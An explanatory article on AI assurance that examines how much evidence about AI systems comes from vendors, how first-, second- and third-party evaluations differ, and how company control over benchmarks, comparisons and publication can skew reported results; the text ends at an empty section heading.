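# Vendor-generated evidence in AI assurance and the independence of evaluators

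## What is assurance evidence, and who can produce it?

AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence about an AI system so that other people can decide how much to trust it. Those people include the hospital or bank that buys the system, the regulator that permits its use, the insurer that covers it and the members of the public it affects. Hardly any of them can examine the system directly, so they depend on test results, certificates, audit reports, published studies and other documents, many of which come from the vendor, the company that builds or sells the system.

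AI assurance takes its vocabulary from accounting, product safety and software engineering, and people use the words in conflicting ways. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) treats audit as one part of assurance. In that paper, an audit examines what a system produces, usually after deployment, while assurance also covers how the organisation built the system and continues throughout the system's life. Others use the two words interchangeably. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN calls the terms "so semantically charged it's almost impossible to know what we're actually talking about" in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a Fathom article that draws on interviews with professional evaluators.

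### The basic terms

Evaluation, the broadest term, here means any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them, as in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A guide from public AI bodies in nine countries and the European Union, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), uses the word only for a set of tasks given to a model, and notes that many people would call that a benchmark.

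Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, or whether a particular claim about it is true. Validation checks whether the system serves its purpose. A model that reads X-rays may pass verification by reaching the promised accuracy on the agreed test images, yet fail validation because the clinic that bought it has older machines and sicker patients. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, applies verification to results already obtained and validation to an intended future use. An audit is a structured check of claims or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The ISO/IEC standard requires the criteria to exist before the audit begins.

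*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes how a product comes to be attested. Someone first sets a requirement. A test, inspection or audit then produces evidence, and someone decides whether it shows that the product meets the requirement. Only after that decision does anyone issue an attestation, which is a formal statement that the product conforms. This is self-attestation if the vendor issues the statement about its own product, with no outside check before it takes effect, and certification if a third party issues it. In accreditation, an authoritative body formally recognises that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is competent and impartial. According to *Accreditation*, an archived NIST guide, this involves checking the staff, equipment, facilities and procedures of the organisation being accredited.

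If an early step in the chain is flawed, sound work in the later steps cannot make up for it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to know whether a coffee pot is electrically safe. If the chosen standard covers the cord but not the heating element, a competent laboratory can test the pot correctly and an honest certifier can certify it, but the buyer still won't know whether the pot is safe.

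### First, second and third parties

Assurance professionals also classify evidence by who produced it. First-party evidence comes from the vendor. A second-party assessment comes from the buyer or someone acting for the buyer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives the example of a public agency that checks an AI product for bias as part of a purchase. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is neither vendor nor buyer, whoever pays for it. Under StandardsPortal's *conformity assessment approaches*, a manufacturer may test, inspect and declare conformity, and a buyer may test, but only a third party may certify or accredit.

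Work done by an outside firm can still count as first-party. The ISO/IEC standard classes an activity this way if an external body performs it on the vendor's behalf and under the vendor's control, as when a consultant carries out a company's internal audit.

Authors in the AI literature classify auditors differently, so one accounting firm doing one job could be given four different labels. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor "external" if the examined organisation hires it and "third-party" if it does not. *AI auditing* (2024) calls every auditor under contract to the examined company "internal", including the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. In the Fathom interviews, Sullivan calls audit firms and certification bodies the second party.

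### Seven questions about one piece of evidence

Party labels identify a single producer, but producing evidence takes several steps, and different people may control each one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Dividing the process slightly further gives seven questions.

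1. Who chose what to test? The choice covers the version of the product, the risks, the groups of users and the conditions of use.
2. Who built the test? Someone has to select the test items, word the prompts and fix the scoring rule. Often no ready-made test exists. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she works with the client to define what "good" means in every engagement.
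3. Who ran it? The person running a test controls the settings and the number of attempts, and decides what to do with runs that fail.
4. Who held the raw data? Without the individual outputs and logs, nobody else can recheck a score.
5. Who wrote the conclusion? The same error rate can support "suitable for screening" or "use only with a specialist present".
6. Who decided on publication? This includes the date and the amount of detail, as well as whether anything appears at all.
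7. Who paid?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test depends on. It describes a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI institutes jointly tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document records that Kenya ran any model. In the twelve African evaluation projects the paper examines, teams that controlled the design but not those resources never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and based on public documents, but the distinction also applies to vendors. A company that supplies the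 model and sets the terms of access can shape a report without writing any of it.

### A hospital buys a diagnostic model

Suppose that a hospital wants to buy a model that flags possible tumours on chest X-rays. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 55 per cent of US hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. The vendor sends the hospital four documents. The first is a system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests and their results. The second is a certificate for the vendor's management system, which covers how the company organises its AI work. The third is a test report that the vendor commissioned from a private laboratory, and the fourth is a study in a medical journal. The table gives one plausible set of answers to the seven questions, though real contracts vary.

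| | System card | Management-system certificate | Commissioned test report | Academic study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose what to test | Vendor | Standard's authors; vendor chose which departments to include | Vendor | Researchers |
| Built the test | Vendor | Standard's authors and certifier | Laboratory, with vendor's approval | Researchers |
| Ran it | Vendor | Certifier | Laboratory | Researchers, on software that the vendor configured |
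| Held the raw data | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, under the contract | University |
| Wrote the conclusion | Vendor | Certifier | Laboratory, after vendor's comments | Researchers, one of them a vendor employee |
| Decided on publication | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Researchers |
| Paid | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Public grant; vendor gave a free licence |

The vendor controls every step behind the system card. If it had used a public set of X-rays that a university assembled, only the second of the seven answers would change.

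The hospital's main difficulty with the certificate is that it covers the vendor's procedures. An outside body examined those procedures and reached its own conclusion, and an accreditation body may have checked the certifier. But nobody in that process had to measure how many tumours the model misses, so even an accurate certificate can leave the hospital's medical question unanswered.

The commissioned report does address the medical question and carries a laboratory's name, but whether it counts as third-party evidence depends on how much the vendor controlled. Under the definition above, payment alone does not decide this. However, the vendor also chose the question, approved the test, kept the data and could have withheld the report, so the hospital cannot know whether an earlier laboratory reached a worse result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) classes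 work by outside contractors as self-assessment when it lacks robust safeguards against conflicts of interest, as this report does.

The academic study gives the vendor the least control, though the vendor is still involved in three of the seven links. Mixed cases like this are common. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) checked the author lists, funding and disclosures of 421 papers on commercial radiology products and classed 45 per cent as independent of the vendor. This check identifies who wrote the conclusion and who paid, but it might miss a vendor that selected the images or tuned the software for the study. Hospitals rely on such papers for lack of better evidence, since the clinical evidence that manufacturers must assemble for EU certification is not public.

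The hospital could also produce a fifth document, a second-party assessment, by running the model on its own past X-rays. It would then control nearly every link. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* records that, among US hospitals using machine learning, the share that reported evaluating accuracy for all or most of their models rose from 62.6 per cent in 2023 to 70.7 per cent in 2024. The vendor could still update the model, however, and as Kalkar and colleagues argue, a finding about one version needs a fresh review when the next arrives.

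### Why vendors produce most of the evidence

Vendors produce much of the evidence, and this can be explained without assuming bad faith. Testing an AI system takes the model itself, data about its training and use, people who understand it, and computing power, and the vendor is the first to have all four. Outsiders can test a model before release only by invitation, and some models are never released. After release, most outside evaluators get what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, which means they can send queries and read the outputs but cannot inspect the model's internal workings.

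Companies also tend to have more skill and money for evaluating their systems than outside evaluators do. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, judged companies' internal evaluations to be more mature and robust than independent ones at that time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects third-party evaluators to be short of resources often enough that its guide advises them on limiting the number of test items and trials. Some developers reduce the cost for outside researchers by offering them free credits to run their models, but Adan and colleagues count such credits as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them.

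Regulation often increases the vendor's share of the evidence by placing the burden of proof on the seller, as the EU's medical device rules do. This is sensible because the company that profits from a product then pays to show that it works. Internal teams also typically carry out the risk assessments for the most capable general-purpose models, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body. It reports that third parties can confirm the results, add methodological independence or supply missing expertise.

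### Knowledge and interest

The central trade-off is that the people who know most about a system also gain most from a good result. The engineers who trained the X-ray model know which images confused it, but their employer loses the sale if the hospital finds out. An outsider with no stake in the sale may never learn about those images. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem for AI companies generally. Company statements can draw on inside access but lack the credibility of a disinterested source, while third parties may have that credibility but often lack the access they need to assess risk.

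The trade-off has exceptions on both sides. The hospital knows its own patients, scanners and staff far better than the vendor does, and a close-knit development team can talk itself out of its doubts. Outsiders can gain inside access by signing a contract, but the contract usually lets the vendor influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Auditors who refuse any formal tie keep their freedom but, as *AI auditing* points out, typically struggle to get the information they need. Judging an evaluator's independence is therefore harder than checking whether it has a contract.

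More disclosure does not fully solve the problem. Industry groups told NTIA that companies would look less hard for faults if the law forced them to publish their internal assessments. This argument serves the groups' interests, but it could be right, because an engineer who expects a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer to read a memo may write it differently. Still, it is a better argument for keeping some internal assessments private than for relying on them alone.

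Governments and industries manage the trade-off mainly through three arrangements. In independent verification and validation (IV&V), people separate from the builders check during development that the system meets its specification and serves its purpose. In third-party certification or audit, an outside body compares a product, process or organisation with written criteria and reports a conclusion. In self-attestation, the vendor formally states that it meets a requirement, with no outside check before the statement takes effect.

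## How much of the evidence about AI systems comes from the companies that sell them?

There appears to be no single figure for the share of AI evidence that vendors produce. Nobody keeps a register of every test run on AI systems, and the vendors' share of the published ones depends heavily on whether researchers count companies, products, reports or individual test scores. For example, outsiders seem to produce most of the scores on public leaderboards, but the report that accompanies a new model comes from its developer almost by definition.

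Four recent studies each measure part of the evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered test scores from leaderboards and other public sources. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, compared what developers and outsiders publish about the effects of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored how much the developers of these models disclose, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the makers of AI agents disclose.

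| Study | Sample and date | Coding method | What the shares are out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues, *Evaluation Cards* | About 102,000 results on 5,816 models, June 2026 | Each record's own label for its evaluator | Pairs of one model and one benchmark |
| Reuel and colleagues, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | 186 developers' release reports and 248 later sources, collected July to October 2025 | Annotators scored detail from 0 to 3 on seven topics | Reports, topic by topic |
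| Wan and colleagues | Flagship models of 13 companies, 2025 | Two people scored each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators | Companies |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025 | Annotators filled in 45 fields from public information, and a second person reviewed each entry | Products |

### Scores on public benchmarks

Vendors supply a small share of the scores in *Evaluation Cards*. The developer was the only source for 15.1 per cent of results on benchmarks for AI agents, 12.5 per cent on general benchmarks and 0.8 per cent on safety benchmarks.

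These figures reflect how people produce benchmark scores and where the researchers looked for them. A university group with an automated test can run it on thousands of downloadable models, and each run adds to the outsiders' total, while a developer mostly tests its own products. The researchers also took much of their data from leaderboards and from the output of widely shared testing software. Tests that developers design and keep private cannot appear in these sources. The 0.8 per cent therefore covers only safety benchmarks with public scores and does not mean that outsiders do nearly all safety testing.

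The same data show that readers can rarely compare a vendor's score with somebody else's. Of the collection's 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2 per cent had results from only one party. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for just 180 pairs, or fewer than four in every thousand.

Rerunning the test is also difficult. An outsider needs at least the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. In the 180 pairs with both kinds of source, the developers' records contained none of these settings, and the outsiders' records contained only 16.6 per cent of them.

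Famous models get much more attention than the average model. *Evaluation Cards* lists 213 results from 19 organisations for OpenAI's GPT-5, but 95 per cent of them were reported without at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them exactly.

### Who reports on social impacts

The main comparison for effects on society is the 2025 study by Reuel and colleagues. It covers bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, privacy, environmental impact, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Reuel and colleagues scored each report on each topic, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for only a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result.

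First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap appeared on all seven topics after controlling for the year, the type of organisation and whether the AI model was openly available. Among large developers, Google averaged 1.30 in its release reports, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party papers and leaderboards by topic, so a paper about bias entered the sample because it evaluated bias. They included a developer's release report because a model had come out, and scored it zero on every topic it left out. They also kept only peer-reviewed third-party papers, which tend to describe their methods. The averages show that a reader who wants detail on these topics will seldom find it in the developer's release report, but not that a typical outside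 evaluator works three times as carefully as a typical developer. The researchers scored how detailed the reporting was without judging whether the tests were sound.

The overall split between first-party and third-party sources in this study is misleading, because the researchers' search rules largely determined how many of each they found. A different choice of models or search terms would have changed the ratio. Of the 248 later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers, while in the other 20 a developer reported on its own model alongside competitors' models. Adding the 186 release reports to the 17 gives 203 first-party sources and 211 third-party ones, almost an even split.

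Outsiders cover bias, harmful content and unequal performance fairly well because they can study them by querying a model and reading the answers. They cannot learn in this way how much electricity the training used or what the data workers earned. Only 8 per cent of the developers' release reports mentioned data and moderation labour at all, and third parties had published almost nothing on it. Nearly all the evidence on such topics has to come from vendors, who publish very little.

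Developers can also stop supplying evidence. Their reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and their reporting on bias also declined. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who work for model developers to find out why. One of them, at a commercial company, said evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A vendor's share of the evidence can therefore fall because it publishes less, even if outsiders evaluate no more than before.

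### What developers disclose about outside testing

The social-impact study left out joint work between developers and specialist evaluators such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, because that work mostly concerns other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The public usually gets evidence about those tests from the developer's own documents. Wan and colleagues checked the contents of such documents and other public information for the latest edition of their index, from December 2025.

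Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. Those four and Amazon named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks for commercial reasons, since good capability scores help sell a model and published risks may help someone sue.

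Readers can check very little of this material. AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and IBM alone did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions may score well because it has memorized the answers.

A company that names no outside evaluator may still have used one, so the figure of five in 13 measures disclosure and gives only a minimum for outside testing. The index also relies heavily on the companies it scores. Seven of them wrote the reports that the team scored, and the team compiled the other six reports from public information. All 13 could then respond to their first scores, and the average rose by almost ten points after companies clarified or added information. These exchanges probably made the index more accurate, but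 they also made each company's score depend partly on how much effort it put into answering.

According to the summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74 per cent the year before. The average score also fell, from 58 to 41 out of 100, partly because the test was harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, and the team had tightened others.

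Agents have even less outside testing on record. Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents they studied and no information about third-party testing for 23, so at least 18 had neither. They could document third-party testing only for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

These figures cover tests of the agent itself. Most of the agents run on a model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and the model's developer may have tested it extensively. But an agent also has tools, memory and permission to act, which can create dangers that testing the model alone would miss. Perplexity's Comet browser, one of the most autonomous products in the index, had no published safety evaluation or third-party test of its own.

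Compliance documents are much more common than safety results. All but five of the agents had at least one documented compliance standard, such as the security standards SOC 2 and ISO 27001. HubSpot, whose software lets businesses build their own agents, lists several of these standards and names an outside firm that tried to break into the product, but does not give the firm's methods or results. A simple count of third-party tests would include this one, although a buyer learns little more than that it took place.

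Neither index counts the individual tests in a system card. A developer that ran forty safety tests itself and hired an outside laboratory for one biology test would get credit for naming an outside evaluator, as would a developer that gave half of its tests to outsiders. A proper tally would list each test by risk area and record who designed it, who paid for it, who ran it and how much effort it took. Without a record of effort, a quick automated check would count the same as a month of expert work.

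### Published studies of radiology products

The share is clearer in medicine because researchers can check who wrote and funded each published study. Antonissen and colleagues, for example, classed 45 per cent of radiology papers as independent.

Manufacturers did not necessarily write the other 55 per cent, since hospital doctors may have designed and led a study for which the vendor supplied money or one of the authors. The percentage is also a share of papers, and some products have more papers than others. A product with no published study is not counted at all, and a hospital considering it has only the vendor's own material and whatever tests the hospital can run itself.

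A regulator would see a different share of vendor evidence than a journal reader would. Most journal papers on a product could be independent even though its manufacturer put together the unpublished EU certification file.

### Waymo's 82 per cent

Vendor and public data can mix in a single result, as in one prominent figure from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

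The calculation compares the number of injury crashes per mile for Waymo's cars with the same rate for human drivers. If human drivers had 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, Waymo's cars would have had 18 over the same distance.

Waymo holds the original data for the first rate, since its cars and computers record the miles and the details of each crash. It also chose the human baseline for the second rate. Choosing a comparable baseline involves several decisions, including which roads and times of day to use. The analyst must also allow for minor injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police, because a driverless car's sensors will record many collisions that would otherwise go unrecorded.

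If the true human figure were 75 crashes instead of 100, Waymo's 18 would be a reduction of 76 per cent, and if it were 50, the reduction would be 64 per cent. An error in the baseline could therefore change the headline figure considerably, but the baseline would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to have a worse record than human drivers.

Outsiders can check some of these inputs. US rules require companies to report injury crashes involving driverless cars to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, which publishes the reports, so anyone can check Waymo's crash count against them. Researchers can also build their own human baseline from police and traffic statistics. The mileage is harder to verify because it comes from Waymo's logs. Waymo also holds the video and sensor data that would show what its car did in a disputed crash. The 82 per cent figure is first-party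 evidence, but outsiders can examine it far more thoroughly than most scores in a system card.

### What the counts leave out

All of these counts rely on public information. A vendor may run hundreds of tests and publish ten, and outsiders cannot work out the proportion. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Models used only internally may never get a public report. Third-party evaluators have seldom filled this gap, since they have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

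Published evidence also leaves out tests that buyers keep private. Hospitals that check the accuracy of their models have little reason to publish the results, and banks and insurers may do similar work on the systems they buy. Because vendors and buyers both hold unpublished evidence, including it could raise or lower the vendors' share.

The label "third-party" can also obscure how much an assessment depends on the vendor. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. An outside researcher estimating a model's energy use, for example, may have to start from the developer's statement about its computing power, and if that statement is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. Kalkar and colleagues point out that even evaluators with private access have sometimes had very little time to finish their work.

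Author lists are a poor guide to who did what. In all three joint government exercises that Adan and colleagues examined, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Counting the names in the reports would credit all participants equally, including any with no documented part in running the models.

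## Does the result change when the vendor produces the evidence?

A vendor's control over the evidence would matter little if outsiders got the same results. Medicine has the best data on whether they do, because researchers have spent decades comparing company-sponsored trials with other trials. There is much less research on AI, and it is newer.

A company can get a flattering result from honest data in four ways. It can choose a question that its product answers well, compare the product with a weak rival, publish only its better results, or describe a true result too favorably. Medical researchers give a similar list (Medical Xpress, 2017).

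### Sponsored trials in medicine

The standard work is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. It combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored drug and medical device studies with studies funded in other ways. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

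Sponsored studies found favourable results for the product's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). These risk ratios compare how often studies were favourable, not how large a benefit they found. If 60 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Nineteen papers looked at the size of the benefit, but they reported it too differently for the reviewers to combine. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

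The reviewers used standard checks of study methods and found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who receives which treatment. An assessor using the same checks would therefore not have found the cause of the gap.

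Some of the gap may reflect which trials get funded rather than bias. A company has good reason to pay for a large trial only when it already expects the product to work, while a public funder may prefer questions that are still open. The review compares existing studies, so it cannot separate this effect from bias. The same doubt applies to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, in which results favoured the sponsor in 92.1 per cent of trials with only industry funding and 80.1 per cent of those with mixed funding.

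Sponsors have the opportunity to influence results. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor.

The medical evidence is a good reason to look for a sponsorship effect in AI, and to expect that sound-looking methods will not rule one out, but it cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect. Trials in one area of medicine often have similar designs and measure similar outcomes, whereas AI developers choose from hundreds of benchmarks. Benchmarks are also far cheaper to run than trials, so outsiders can repeat them more easily, but a vendor can also run them many times and keep the best result. These differences could make the effect larger or smaller than in medicine,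 so applying the 1.27 to AI would be a guess.

### Choosing the question

DeepSeek's report on its open-weight V4 Pro model implied that it was about as capable as US models released roughly two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the model about eight months behind the leading US models.

As far as CAISI could tell, DeepSeek had not inflated its scores. CAISI reproduced the company's result on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. A wider gap appeared on tests that DeepSeek's report left out. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

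CAISI also has an interest in the result, since it is a US agency assessing a Chinese competitor and it built PortBench itself. It committed to its whole set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well, but the set could still happen to suit US models.

Developers' choices of benchmark vary widely. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 per cent were each highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5 per cent appeared in only one release. This variation gives each developer a great deal of freedom in choosing which results to highlight, and it leaves readers with few scores they can compare. It doesn't prove that developers hide bad results, because new abilities need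 new tests and old tests become too easy.

### Choosing the comparison

Most claims about a new model are that it beats others, so a vendor can gain as much from a rival's low score as from its own high one. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. Eight reran all the rival models under one set-up, while 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports.

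Copied scores can mislead because they depend heavily on the test set-up. *Rollout Cards* (2026) describes how LLaMA-65B, with identical weights, got two scores 14.9 percentage points apart on the same multiple-choice exam. For AI agents, the largest factor is often the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on a coding benchmark by up to 11 per cent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 per cent. A vendor that tunes a scaffold for its own model and tests rival models in a generic one could create a lead of that size.

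Copying a rival's scores from its own report does not always favour the vendor, since that report probably shows the rival at its best. The problem also extends beyond vendors. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed to improve models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The replicators found no improvement, because the papers had reported scores for the original models well below those published elsewhere.

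### Publishing the best of many results

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the variant's true level plus a random error, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each variant has a 93.3 per cent chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard errors above its true level. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50 per cent. The published score therefore has about a 50 per cent chance of being at least 1.5 standard errors too high.

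The average overstatement is almost the same. If every variant has true level μ and standard error σ, the expected value of the published score is

μ + σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Z₁₀)] ≈ μ + 1.54σ,

where each Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The multiplier is 0.56 for two variants, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. All ten measurements can be perfectly honest. Collecting four times as much data for each variant would halve the standard error, and with it the overstatement. The overstatement is also smaller if all the variants answer the same questions, because they then share some of their luck.

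Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this kind of selection was possible on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. Some developers tested many variants there privately and could then publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, the researchers traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. According to the paper's conference version, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

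To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, where many of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A simulation suggested bigger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

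LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, and that the simulated gains depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It also said that any developer could test variants privately. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that choosing a better variant differs from choosing a lucky one, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

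The formula above helps explain the disagreement over luck. One of the identical copies had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95 per cent interval, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of ten such copies would score about 17 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of only about 5 points. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many votes a score is based on, and LMArena is right that luck matters little once a model has collected thousands of new votes.

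The defence of choosing the better variant works only if the developer releases the variant it tested. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported by The Decoder).

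Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, a score from private testing is preliminary until the released model has enough new votes. A developer that lists a model shortly before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Developers may still test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for every private score to be published and for a public limit on the number of variants, but the policy includes neither.

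### Reading too much into a true result

The medical reviews show that conclusions can favour a sponsor even when the results do not. In the review of sponsored studies, conclusions agreed with results less often than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). A separate Cochrane review compared systematic reviews, which summarise earlier trials, with and without financial conflicts of interest. Those with conflicts had favourable conclusions about twice as often (risk ratio 1.98, interval 1.26 to 3.11). There was no evidence that their results differed, but only two studies had compared results, while seven had compared conclusions.

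AI developers have similar room for interpretation. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems that uses automated tests to decide whether a model's code works. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of the software projects involved to review code that had passed, and found that they would have rejected many of the changes. The sample covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Still, a developer whose model scores 80 per cent would go beyond the evidence by telling customers that the model can do 80 per cent of such work to a professional standard.

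Baack and colleagues also found that developers present the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on what they want to emphasise about a model. A reader who checks only whether the score is correct will miss this.

### When outsiders rerun the tests

When outsiders have repeated a developer's test, their scores have often matched the developer's. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its scores with those the developers had reported.

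| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Six of the seven developers that had published a score reported a higher one than Epoch AI found, and across all seven the reported scores averaged 1.1 points higher. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that the company had endorsed. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, but the comparison could easily have missed a small bias, because no single gap below about four points would have been significant.

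A wider comparison, SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (March 2026), found a larger gap. Across 194 matched pairs of scores, developers' figures were 5.0 points higher on average than independent ones (interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers. The estimate is rough, because a language model did much of the matching and the project's own audit lists 27 methodological problems. SPAR Research's *How We Built This* also describes a gap of 0.2 points as "typical" of the average, which is hard to reconcile with 5.0.

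The independent score may be the wrong one, so even a reliable five-point gap would not show that developers exaggerate by five points. Epoch AI found that some of the companies that host open models cut answers short or returned errors, which lowered the models' scores. Its own coding results had a similar weakness, since models did significantly better after it upgraded its scaffold, test environment and limits on text length in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI also measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while the developer reported 65. It attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify them.

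These reruns suggest that invented scores are uncommon among leading developers, at least on well-known public tests. They provide little evidence about the private tests in system cards, which outsiders cannot repeat.

### The case for vendors' evidence

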